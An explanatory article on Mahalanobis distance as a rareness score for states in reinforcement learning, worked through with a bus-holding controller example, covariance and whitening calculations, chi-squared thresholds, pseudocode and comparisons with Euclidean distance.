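# Mahalanobis distance as a measure of unfamiliar states in reinforcement learning

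## When is a state unfamiliar to a reinforcement-learning agent, and why does it matter?

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, researchers use this distance to score how unfamiliar a situation is to the program. A program with experience of ordinary situations may misjudge an unusual one without its output looking any different. If a score that takes little compute could pick out such situations in advance, engineers would know where to distrust the program. Whether the Mahalanobis distance can do this depends partly on which of several meanings of "unfamiliar" is intended.

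### A controller for buses

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent. At each decision, the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a reward, a single number for how good the immediate result was. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over time.

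One example is holding buses at stops, the task used in the most direct test of the score. Buses that leave the terminal evenly spaced tend to bunch together along the route. A late bus finds more passengers at the next stop, takes longer to board them and falls further behind, while the bus after it finds fewer passengers and catches up. *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) plots a day of service on route 3 in the Chinese city of Chengdu, where many buses departed at nearly even intervals but bunched together further down the line. The usual remedy is to keep a bus at a stop for some seconds after its passengers have boarded, and the agent has to decide how many seconds.

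Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Disentangling aleatoric and epistemic risks in bus fleet control*, study this problem on a simulated line with 22 stops, where a bus leaves each terminal every 360 seconds from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. Passenger arrivals and traffic speeds vary randomly. When boarding ends, the agent receives the state: the identities of the bus and stop, the direction, the time period, the speed on the current stretch of road, the forward headway (the time gap to the bus ahead), and the backward headway (the time gap to the bus behind). Its action is how long to hold the bus, from zero to a fixed maximum.

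The reward comes from an earlier paper, *Single agent robust deep reinforcement learning for bus fleet control* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2025). It is highest, at zero, when both headways equal a target, and it falls as they move away from the target or from each other. With a target of 360 seconds, a bus with a forward headway of 300 seconds and a backward headway of 420 seconds receives a reward of −120, losing 60 for the distance from the target and 60 for the imbalance. The reward drops by another 20 if either headway exceeds a set tolerance.

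A hold at one stop changes the gaps at many later stops, so the agent must judge it by the return rather than by the next reward alone. The return is the sum of all rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less. It equals r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and Zheng used γ = 0.99. At that value, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

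The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. A neural network called the critic estimates Q-values, and in the bus study a second network, the actor, holds the policy. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates, so the critic's mistakes soon make buses wait for the wrong length of time.

Both networks learn from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Zhang and Zheng's buffer holds up to a million transitions, and each training step uses a random batch of 2,048. For practical purposes, the buffer's contents are the agent's experience, so whether a state is familiar depends on what the buffer contains.

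### Estimates without data

If there were only a few hundred states, the critic could be a table with one cell for each state and action, and an empty cell would show where data was missing. Most problems have too many states for that. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites the board game Go, which has 10¹⁷⁰ states, and headways vary continuously, so no table could list them all. A neural network replaces the table with a formula that gives a number for any state, whether or not the data include it. If the forward headway is one hour, which no bus on the line has ever had, the network still outputs a number in the same form as the one for six minutes. This is extrapolation, because the number comes from weights that training adjusted to fit other states, with no recorded outcome for a one-hour headway to constrain it.

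The size of a Q-value also may not show that a state is unfamiliar. Duan, He and colleagues (2025), in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, trained a critic on a simulated roundabout and then showed it traffic that combined familiar elements in ways absent from the training data. The critic assigned these states Q-values similar to those of familiar states, which they interpreted as a sign of memorisation.

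Actions can lack data just as states can. The GPS logs that Shen and colleagues collected in Chengdu come from buses that nobody held, so the only action in them is a hold of zero seconds. A critic trained on the raw logs would still output a value for a sixty-second hold, although the logs contain no such hold. Shen and colleagues filled the gap by treating random delays in the logs as deliberate holds. They worked from logs because trial and error on a real line means passenger complaints and higher operating costs until the policy improves.

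An isolated wrong number would do limited harm. What makes it spread is the way critics learn. Waiting for a complete return before each update is slow, so the usual training target for a state s and action a is

y = r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy would take there. The second term is the critic's own estimate. Training on one's own later estimates goes by the name of bootstrapping.

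Suppose the critic overrates a badly bunched state by 1,000 points. If a bus at the previous stop always reaches that state, the target at that stop is 990 points too high, and ten stops back the excess is still about 904. If only one bus in ten reaches it, the excess at the previous stop is 99. Errors can also arise at every step and add up. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) gives the growth factor for this accumulated error as 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. It partly reduces the error by making each update span a block of several actions. With blocks of five, the factor drops to about 20.

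Kim and Lee (2026), in *Frictional Q-Learning*, write the same process as an equation. They define extrapolation error as the gap between an action's true value and the value computed from the buffer alone. This error is the mismatch between recorded and real transitions at the current state plus the discounted extrapolation error of the next states. Giving more weight to relevant transitions does not help when the buffer contains none for a state-action pair.

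An update at one state can also wrongly shift the values of others, including the state that supplies the target, because one set of weights serves all states (*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, 2018). If the agent learns from data that a different policy produced, training may not return to that state often enough to correct the error. The "deadly triad" is this combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and learning from another policy's data. All three are hard to give up, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still ranks their interaction as the central open problem in the theory of the field.

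Once it controls a real system, a policy trained offline on a fixed dataset may visit states that the data covers poorly. According to *Robo-ValueRL* (2026), this results in miscalibrated critics and unstable further learning.

### Checking an estimate against a recorded run

A critic's value-estimation error is its predicted Q-value minus a reference value, usually the Monte Carlo return. This return is the discounted reward that the agent actually collected after that state in a recorded run. If a bus earns −120 at each of its last ten decisions, the Monte Carlo return at the first of them is about −1,147. If the critic predicted −900, it overestimated the value by 247, so its error is +247.

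The comparison is less clean than it looks. A Q-value is an average over everything that might happen next, and a recorded run contains one thing that did happen. Tomorrow a bus could leave the same stop with the same headways, meet two red lights and a school class, and finish with a very different return. A later version of Zhang and Zheng's paper makes the point explicitly: a single return is not the conditional expected value. The measured error therefore splits in two,

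predicted Q − return = (predicted Q − expected return) + (expected return − return),

and only the first bracket is the critic's fault.

The second bracket can be large. If a state's returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 points, even a perfect critic, one that predicts the expected return exactly, would have an average absolute error of about 240 points there. Averaging the returns of a hundred runs from the identical state would reduce the standard deviation of the reference to 30 points. This is possible in a simulator but not on a real street, and recorded runs normally supply only one return per state. In any test of a rareness score, measured error will therefore rise with unusualness if outcomes happen to be more random in the unusual states, even when the critic is perfect.

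### Rare, distant, poorly known, noisy

A state is rare if the buffer contains few or no states like it. Duan and colleagues distinguish states that have merely become more or less probable since training from states that had zero probability in training, because more data of the same kind helps only with the former.

A state's distance from the mean doesn't always reflect how many similar states are in the buffer. At a stop near the end of a line, for example, buses might nearly always arrive in pairs. The first bus in each pair has a forward headway of about 660 seconds and a backward headway of about 60, and the second has the reverse. The mean is 360 and 360, so a perfectly spaced bus would be at distance zero even though such buses are extremely rare at that stop. A state can also be far from the mean but well represented in the buffer. Suppose a level crossing near another stop delays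 one bus in a hundred by ten minutes. Those buses are far from the mean, but if the buffer has 50,000 transitions from that stop, it contains about 500 examples of what follows such a delay.

An engineer wants to find states where the critic has epistemic uncertainty, meaning that its estimate rests on too little data and would change with more. This uncertainty often accompanies rarity, but it depends on all of the critic's inputs, including some that a score may leave out. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang mention buses that run only at peak times, such as the thirteenth bus of a morning rush, which gather far less experience than the rest of the fleet. The critic takes the bus's identity as an input, but a score computed only from headways will rate such a bus as ordinary whenever its headways are ordinary. A score can also miss changes in the environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework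 for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts any mismatch between training and deployment as out-of-distribution, including unusual states and changes in how the environment responds to actions. After a city retimes its traffic lights, every headway may look normal even though holding a bus for thirty seconds now has a different effect.

Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the environment that remains however much data the agent has. At a stop outside a railway station, two buses with identical headways can have quite different returns because a train arrived just after one of them. After ten thousand departures, the critic may estimate the average return correctly, but individual returns will still vary around it as much as before.

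Telling noise apart from lack of data is hard even for methods built to do so. Zhang and Zheng trained an ensemble, a set of critics or "heads" with different random starting weights, expecting the heads to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. They then tested a variant whose only added safeguard was a penalty on disagreement. Its reward averaged about −926,000 over three training runs, against −435,000 for their full method with ten heads. They first said the variant failed because it treated the randomness of traffic as missing data. In the later version of the paper, they no longer claim this cause is proven and report the failure only as an observation.

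Their account of the rareness score changed in a similar way. The score is a Mahalanobis distance computed from the two headways, so despite its name it measures how far a state is from the mean and does not directly measure how often such states occur. In the first version, a high score marked "precisely the kind of state where epistemic risk is highest". The later version describes the score as a measure of distance from the fitted distribution, "not epistemic uncertainty itself". The robotics study *SEVI* (2026) makes this distinction from the start. It uses the Mahalanobis distance only to establish how unusual its test conditions were, and treats the reliability of its safety critic under those conditions as a separate measurement. Distances were above 8.5 in altered runs of a USB task, against an average of about 1.2 in normal runs.

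The later wording is safer, but the score can still be useful. On many bus lines the data becomes steadily sparser away from the average headways, so a distant state is usually rare, and often one whose value the critic estimates poorly. The paired buses, the level crossing and the thirteenth bus are exceptions to this pattern. Anyone using a Mahalanobis rareness score therefore needs to ask when a state's distance from the mean of past states shows that the critic has too little data to estimate its value.

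## How is a Mahalanobis rareness score computed?

A rareness score compares a new state with a summary of past states. To build the summary, an engineer chooses the features that describe a state, collects past states, assigns each one to a group, and estimates the mean and covariance matrix of the features in each group. A formula then gives the distance of any new state from its group's mean.

The formula comes from anthropology. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis devised it after Nelson Annandale asked in 1920 for help with body measurements of Anglo-Indians in Calcutta, according to *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance* (Chaudhuri, 2020). The usual reference is Mahalanobis (1936), *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics*.

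### Features, past states and groups

*Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026), the later version of the bus study, fits a separate two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve over two variables) to the forward and backward headways at each stop in each direction. The distance therefore uses two of the seven parts of the state, and two others, the stop and the direction, determine which Gaussian applies.

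Numeric labels make poor features because averaging them can give a meaningless result. The average of stop 4 and stop 10 is stop 7, which may have nothing in common with either. Angles cause a similar problem, since 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. In *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026) use wave height and wind speed, but not wind direction, to score how rare the weather around a ship is.

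The features can also cover more than the state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark demonstrated on a simulated lunar lander, lists as options the state alone, the state with the action, and the whole transition to the next state. A transition can be unusual even when both of its states are ordinary, for instance if a bus's forward headway grows by four minutes between neighbouring stops.

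If the state is an image, raw pixels give far too many features. For Atari video games, *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the outputs of the policy network's second-to-last layer. It reduces the number of features further with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) also uses learned features, which a model derives from physical measurements.

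The past states can come from the replay buffer or from fresh runs of the finished policy under normal conditions, as in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues. The same state may score differently depending on the source. Early in training, a poor bus policy causes a lot of bunching, and the buffer may still hold those states. Runs of the finished policy may contain hardly any, so a bunched state would get a high distance even though the critic had trained on many like it. The buffer is therefore the more natural reference for judging the critic.

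Suppose a group, such as one stop in one direction, contains n past states with feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ. Their mean is μ. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of the products (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Each diagonal entry of Σ is the variance of one feature. Every other entry is the covariance of two features, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. Some programs divide by n − 1 instead of n, which changes little once a group has hundreds of states.

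Faulty readings among the past states can inflate Σ and make later faults look normal. To limit this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried a robust estimate called the minimum covariance determinant. It uses only the subset of a given size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact subset.

The rareness score of a new state with features x is then

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

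Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ does what dividing by the variance does for a single number. With one feature, the formula reduces to |x − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations between the state and the mean.

### Two buses at one stop

Take a stop where both headways average 360 seconds. The forward headway has a standard deviation of 90 seconds and the backward headway one of 60, and their correlation is −0.8. The covariance is −0.8 × 90 × 60 = −4,320, so the matrix and its inverse are

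```
Σ   =  |  8100   −4320 |
       | −4320    3600 |

Σ⁻¹ =  | 0.0003429   0.0004115 |
       | 0.0004115   0.0007716 |
```

Inverting a two-by-two matrix means swapping the two diagonal entries, changing the sign of the other two, and dividing every entry by the determinant, which here is 8,100 × 3,600 − 4,320² = 10,497,600.

State A has headways of 450 and 300 seconds, a deviation of (+90, −60). State B has headways of 450 and 420, a deviation of (+90, +60). For a deviation (u, v), the formula expands to

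d² = 0.0003429u² + 2(0.0004115)uv + 0.0007716v².

The first and last terms are each 2.78 for both states. The middle term is −4.44 for A and +4.44 for B. So A has d² = 1.11 and d = 1.05, while B has d² = 10 and d = 3.16.

The sign of the middle term matters because of how headways arise. When one bus runs late and its neighbours keep their spacing, the gap ahead grows and the gap behind shrinks. State A roughly fits this pattern. In state B both gaps are long, so the bus ahead and the bus behind are 870 seconds apart instead of 720, which a delay to the middle bus alone cannot cause.

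Reversing the signs of all the deviations together does not change the score. A bus that is early by the same margins as A is late, with headways of 270 and 420 seconds, also scores 1.05.

### Whitening

The score d is also the ordinary length of the vector produced by whitening, a linear transformation that gives every feature a variance of one and removes the correlations between features. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) describes the most common version. This version first rotates the axes to the eigenvectors of Σ, the perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. It then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, the square root of the matching eigenvalue.

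At the example stop, past headways form a long, thin cloud. Along its long axis, the forward headway rises as the backward headway falls, and the standard deviation is 103.5 seconds. Along its short axis, both headways rise together, and the standard deviation is only 31.3 seconds.

| State | Long axis (seconds) | Divided by 103.5 | Short axis (seconds) | Divided by 31.3 | Length (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
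| A | 108.1 | 1.04 | −4.6 | −0.15 | 1.05 |
| B | 45.8 | 0.44 | 98.0 | 3.13 | 3.16 |

Nearly all of B's score comes from the short axis, where 98 seconds is a large deviation.

Whitening multiplies the deviation by a matrix W to give z = W(x − μ). The squared length of z is (x − μ)ᵀWᵀW(x − μ), which equals d² whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Kessy and colleagues point out that infinitely many matrices satisfy this condition, because rotating whitened data leaves it white. Rotation also preserves length, so every such W gives the same score.

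The easiest choice for hand calculation appears in SAS's *What is Mahalanobis distance* (2012), an explanation from the statistical software company. It writes Σ as LLᵀ, where L, the Cholesky factor, has only zeros above its diagonal, and sets z = L⁻¹(x − μ). For the example stop,

```
L  =  |  90    0 |
      | −48   36 |
```

The first coordinate of z is the forward deviation in standard deviations, which is 1 for both states. The second row of L covers the part of the backward deviation that the forward deviation doesn't explain. For a forward deviation of +90 seconds, the best linear guess for the backward deviation is −48 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36 seconds around that guess. State A's −60 is 12 seconds from the guess, or a third of a standard deviation, so d² = 1 + 1/9 = 1.11. State B's +60 is 108 seconds from it, or three standard deviations, so d² = 1 + 9 = 10.

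### From distance to probability

How often an ordinary state would have a distance as high as 3.16 depends on how the features are distributed. SAS notes that Mahalanobis distance is defined without assuming a distribution, so estimating this frequency requires adding an assumption. The usual one is that the features in a group follow a Gaussian distribution.

Whitening then turns the p features into p independent standard normal variables, and d² is the sum of their squares. By definition, d² therefore follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. This is exact when μ and Σ are known, and approximate when they are estimated from a sample.

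For two features the tail has a simple formula. The density of the whitened data at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), and adding it up over all rings beyond d gives

P(a state is at least as far away as d) = exp(−d²/2).

For A this is 0.57, so more than half of all ordinary states at the stop are at least as far from the mean. For B it is 0.007, or about one state in 150. With a bus every 360 seconds for 13 hours, the stop has about 130 departures a day in each direction, so a state as extreme as B should occur roughly once a day.

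The threshold that 95% of ordinary states stay below satisfies exp(−d²/2) = 0.05, which gives d² = 5.99, or d = 2.45. State B is above this threshold and A is well below it. About six or seven of the day's 130 departures would exceed it even if nothing unusual had happened.

The accuracy of these probabilities depends on how well a Gaussian fits the states. For any distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, d² averages p, which implies only that at most a fraction p/c of states have a d² of c or more. For B, this upper bound is 20%, whereas the Gaussian assumption gives a probability of 0.7%.

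Comparing a state with several groups also changes the probabilities. In the Atari study, Zhang, Sun and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per action, computed d² to each and kept the smallest. They state that this minimum follows the chi-squared distribution, but strictly that holds for the distance to the state's own group. The minimum is never larger than that distance, so fewer ordinary states exceed the threshold than its nominal rate suggests, and the threshold can also miss unfamiliar states.

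### Why scores with different features are not comparable

Each whitened feature adds 1 to d² on average, so ordinary states with p features have an average d² of p and a typical d of about √p. The table gives the 95% thresholds under the Gaussian assumption and how often an ordinary state would reach B's d² of 10.

| Features (p) | Average d² | 95% threshold for d² | 95% threshold for d | Share of ordinary states with d² ≥ 10 |
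|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 5.99 | 2.45 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 7.81 | 2.80 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 18.31 | 4.28 | 44% |
| 50 | 50 | 67.50 | 8.22 | over 99.9% |

A d² of 10 is rare with two features, average with ten and unusually low with fifty. This can make scores incomparable even within one paper. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang used two headways per state for buses but whole observation vectors for four simulated robots, so a rareness of 3 means different things in the two experiments.

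Fixed rules of thumb, such as the common limit of d = 3, have the same weakness. SAS explains that 3 is only a convention, based on a single normal variable staying within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time. With two Gaussian features, 1.1% of ordinary states exceed d = 3, and with ten features 53% do.

Extra features can also hide a real deviation. Suppose an engineer adds eight features that are unrelated to headways and ordinary in state B. On average, they raise its d² from 10 to 18. The threshold rises from 5.99 to 18.31, so state B, which stood out clearly on two features, now typically falls just below the threshold.

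Kim and colleagues convert d² to a common scale using the chi-squared distribution function. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, is the share of ordinary states closer to the mean. A would get 0.43 and B 0.993. This corrects for the number of features, but it relies on the Gaussian assumption for every feature set. It also gives extreme states nearly the same score. With two features, d² values of 20 and 40 both round to 1.000.

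### Pseudocode

The procedure below computes one fit per group and scores new states with the Cholesky factor, which avoids inverting Σ.

```
FIT(past_states)
    for each state s in past_states:
        append features(s) to data[group(s)]
    for each group g:
        n     = number of vectors in data[g]
        mu[g] = (sum of all x in data[g]) / n
        Sigma = (sum of (x − mu[g])(x − mu[g])ᵀ) / (n − 1)
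        L[g]  = Cholesky factor of Sigma      # Sigma = L Lᵀ

SCORE(s)
    g  = group(s)
    z  = solution of L[g] z = features(s) − mu[g]
    d2 = zᵀ z
    return square root of d2                  # d, not d²
```

Almost all of this computation can be done before the agent runs. With two features, each group needs five stored numbers: two means, two variances and a covariance. A line with 22 stops and two directions has at most 44 groups, so 220 numbers are enough to describe them all. Scoring a state while the agent is running then takes only a few multiplications.

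The Cholesky step fails if one feature is an exact linear combination of others, such as headway recorded in both seconds and minutes, or if a group has too few states. Mittag and colleagues handle nearly singular matrices by adding a small constant λ, called a ridge, to every diagonal entry of Σ. The ridge lowers scores, mostly in directions where the states vary little. With λ = 100 in the bus example, B's d² falls from 10 to 9.09 and A's only from 1.11 to 1.10. Since λ is the same for every feature, its effect also depends on the units, so it makes sense to standardise the features first.

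The last line of the pseudocode matters because authors use "distance" for both d and d². The bus study takes the square root, while the lunar-lander benchmark and the Atari study do not. With two features, if an engineer applies 5.99, the limit for d², to d, only about one in 60 million ordinary states will exceed it. Applying 2.45, the limit for d, to d² would flag 29% of ordinary states.

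## Why not use ordinary Euclidean distance?

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between a state and the mean, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. It needs no covariance matrix and takes less computation than the rareness score d. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review of ways to detect unfamiliar inputs, calls it a simple tool but notes that researchers often prefer the Mahalanobis distance because it incorporates the covariance of the familiar data. Euclidean distance doesn't account for how widely each feature normally varies or for correlations between features. The covariance matrix corrects both faults, though the first can also be corrected with less computation.

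### Different spreads

At the example stop, the forward and backward headways both average 360 seconds. Their standard deviations are 90 and 60 seconds, and their correlation is −0.8. Suppose one bus has a forward headway of 468 seconds and a backward headway of 360, while another has a forward headway of 360 and a backward headway of 468. Each is 108 seconds from the mean, so by Euclidean distance they are equally unusual. The rareness score d is 2.0 for the first bus and 3.0 for the second. If headways at the stop follow a Gaussian distribution, about 14% of ordinary departures (about 18 of the 130 each day) are at least as unusual as the first bus, but only 1.1% (one or two a day) are at least as unusual as the second.

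A simpler remedy is standardised Euclidean distance, which divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation before squaring and adding. It gives 1.2 for the first bus and 1.8 for the second. These values have the same ratio as the values of d, but both are too low. At this stop, a change in one headway normally comes with an opposite change in the other. Each of these buses has one headway well above average and the other exactly average, which is more unusual than the size of the deviation alone suggests. For these buses, the Mahalanobis distance also divides by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which turns 1.2 into 2.0 and 1.8 into 3.0.

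### Correlated headways

Standardising the features ignores the covariance between them, as states A and B from the previous section show. A has headways of 450 and 300 seconds, and B has 450 and 420. Both are at a Euclidean distance of about 108 seconds from the mean. Each feature is also exactly one standard deviation from its mean in both states, so their standardised distance is the same, √2 = 1.41. Only the covariance term separates them, giving d = 1.05 for A and 3.16 for B.

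For two features with standardised deviations z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, the formula for the score becomes

d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2ρz₁z₂) / (1 − ρ²).

State A has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, which gives d² = 2/(1 − ρ). State B has z₁ = z₂ = 1, which gives d² = 2/(1 + ρ). The table shows how the two scores would change if the correlation at the stop were different.

| Correlation (ρ) | d for A | d for B |
|---|---|---|
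| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| −0.8 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| −0.95 | 1.01 | 6.32 |

Without correlation, the standardised and Mahalanobis distances are identical, so the covariance term is worth having only to the extent that features vary together.

Headways vary together, mainly because of bunching. Suppose a bus loses 60 seconds at a red light while its neighbours stay on schedule. The headway in front of it grows from 360 seconds to 420, and the headway behind it shrinks from 360 to 300. At the next stop, boarding the extra passengers delays it another 30 seconds, and the bus behind gains 20. If the bus ahead is still on schedule, the headways are now 450 and 250 seconds.

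That state is 142 seconds from the mean, but its d is only 1.99 because many past delays at the stop have followed the same pattern. A bus with headways of 450 and 470 seconds is also 142 seconds from the mean, but its d is 4.50. Zhang and Zheng chose the Mahalanobis distance for the bus study because the variables have different scales and are correlated, and they gave bunching as their example of correlation.

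If the headways are Gaussian, equally likely combinations of headways have the same Mahalanobis distance d, because the probability density is proportional to exp(−d²/2). States at the same Euclidean distance from the mean form a circle, and their densities can differ widely. On the circle 108 seconds from the mean at this stop, d ranges from 1.04 to 3.45. 58% of ordinary states are at least as unusual as those with the lowest d on the circle, compared with about 0.3% for those with the highest. A Euclidean threshold low enough to catch the states with the highest d would also flag many ordinary late buses.

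### Changes of units

Euclidean distance also depends on the units. If an engineer records the forward headway in minutes and the backward headway in seconds, a forward deviation of 90 seconds becomes 1.5 and adds almost nothing to the distance when the backward deviation is 60. Standardising solves this particular problem, because a feature's standard deviation changes by the same factor as its deviations.

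The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under a much larger set of changes. Let y = Mx + b, where M is any invertible matrix and b any constant vector. The new mean is Mμ + b and the new covariance matrix is MΣMᵀ, so the new squared score is

(x − μ)ᵀMᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ M⁻¹M(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

The matrix M cancels, and subtracting the mean removes b. M can mix features as well as rescale them. For example, an engineer might replace the two headways with their sum and their difference. The sum is the gap between the neighbouring buses, and the difference measures the imbalance. At the example stop, the standard deviation is 55.3 seconds for the sum and 142.6 seconds for the difference.

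| Distance | Features | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | headways in seconds | 108 | 108 |
| Euclidean | forward in minutes, backward in seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Euclidean | sum and difference in seconds | 153 | 153 |
| Standardised Euclidean | headways, any units | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Standardised Euclidean | sum and difference | 1.18 | 2.72 |
| Mahalanobis (d) | any of these | 1.05 | 3.16 |

With the sum and difference as features, standardised distance separates A from B fairly well, because B's neighbours are 150 seconds further apart than usual. An engineer who knows the problem can therefore get much of the benefit without a covariance matrix.

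We rarely know how to scale the features that a neural network has learned, and their existing scales are partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply one such unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network's output stays the same, and so does the policy. The rescaling changes the Euclidean distance between the hidden features of two states, but not the Mahalanobis distance.

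The invariance does not extend to non-linear conversions. For example, forward headways of 180 and 540 seconds are both two standard deviations from the mean headway, but as frequencies they are 20 and 6.7 buses an hour, and 20 is much further from the average frequency. Keeping only the largest principal components, or adding a ridge to the covariance matrix, also makes the score depend on the original units.

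### Tests with learned features

The first version of the bus study argues for the Mahalanobis distance without testing it against Euclidean distance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance on features from a policy network in their Atari study, which they first posted in September 2021 and revised in August 2022. The final version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), names the method MDX.

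The method adapts an idea from image classification. According to *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Lee and colleagues fitted one Gaussian for each image class to a classifier's features in 2018, to detect unfamiliar and manipulated images. A game-playing policy has no image classes, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues fitted one Gaussian for each action instead.

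Zhang, Sun and colleagues designed MDX to detect random outliers, adversarial outliers (states altered to mislead the agent) and out-of-distribution states. The 2022 revision tested the method on Atari games, and the 2024 version added classical control problems and autonomous driving. They conclude from these experiments that the method is effective. Its effectiveness alone does not show that the covariance terms are needed, since a simpler distance might detect many of the same states.

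How much those terms add depends on how an engineer prepares the features. Principal components are uncorrelated across the data used to compute them, so Euclidean distance on the standardised components equals Mahalanobis distance with a global fit, meaning one mean and one covariance matrix for all states. A full covariance matrix then helps only if it is fitted to a smaller group of states, where the components may be correlated. The terms do matter for raw headways, because standardising alone leaves A and B with the same score.

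Comparing the distances by detection accuracy also needs care, because accuracy depends on the threshold as well as on how well the distance ranks the states. A detector can rank abnormal states above normal ones and still score close to 50% on a balanced test if its threshold is badly placed. The chi-squared formula gives a threshold for d², but it doesn't apply to a Euclidean distance in arbitrary units. The 2024 version adds a variant that uses conformal inference to set the threshold from the scores of held-out normal states. This procedure needs no Gaussian assumption and would also work for Euclidean distance.

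The features change as the agent learns, so a detector has to keep re-estimating its fit from recent states. This is harder with a full covariance matrix than with separate variances. With 50 features, standardising requires 50 variances, whereas a full covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries. The difference matters little for the bus score, which has two headways and so needs either two variances or a covariance matrix with three distinct entries.

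### The cost of dividing by small variances

Dividing by the variance makes the score most sensitive in the directions where past states varied least. Suppose an engineer adds a third feature to the bus score, the error of the onboard clock, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds and no correlation with headways. A bus with average headways and a clock error of 0.5 seconds would have a d of 5, well above B's 3.16. The clock error is unusual, but it doesn't affect passengers or traffic, and it would hardly count in Euclidean distance.

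An engineer can leave out a clock error, but with hundreds of learned features, nobody knows in advance which low-variance directions are irrelevant. Strong correlations also create low-variance directions, and small errors in the estimated correlation greatly change the score along them. If the correlation at the example stop were −0.97 instead of −0.95, B's d would rise from 6.3 to 8.2, while A's would stay at about 1.0.

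Low-variance directions can also be the most informative. At the example stop, the short axis accounts for only 8% of the total variance, yet nearly all of B's score comes from it. Discarding that direction as noise would remove the main evidence that B is unusual.

A ridge is a compromise between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance. As the constant λ grows, the ranking of states approaches the Euclidean ranking. B's d is 3.0 times A's with the original covariance matrix, but only 1.3 times A's with λ = 10,000, which is close to the variance along the long axis.

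### Later work

Some later studies look for cheaper distances, and others change the features before measuring. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which concerns controllers that plan only when it is worthwhile, compares a Mahalanobis distance that includes a ridge with the Tanimoto distance. For a feature vector z and mean m, the Tanimoto distance is

1 − z·m / (‖z‖² + ‖m‖² − z·m).

Euclidean distance needs no covariance matrix, and the number of operations per step grows with the number of features instead of with its square. For 500 features, that means roughly 500 operations instead of 250,000. The comparison fits both detectors to the same runs and sets their thresholds at the same percentiles, so a threshold formula suited to only one of them cannot distort the result.

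Written over a common denominator, the Tanimoto distance is the squared Euclidean distance ‖z − m‖² divided by ‖z‖² + ‖m‖² − z·m, so it also ignores correlation. For the raw headways at the example stop, it is 0.042 for A and 0.036 for B, so the ordinary late bus (A) appears slightly more unusual than the bus with two long gaps (B).

According to *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Mahalanobis distance often misses unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. To address this, a variant called relative Mahalanobis distance compares an input's distance under a group's own fit with its distance under a global fit, so deviations that are equally unusual under both largely cancel out. The paper describes this variant as more robust, but less effective with many features, where correlations are hard to estimate.

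Mahalanobis++, a method by Müller and Hein, instead divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance matrix. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that this is meant to make the features of image classifiers fit the Gaussian assumption better. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that it also stops the score from depending on the length of the feature vector.

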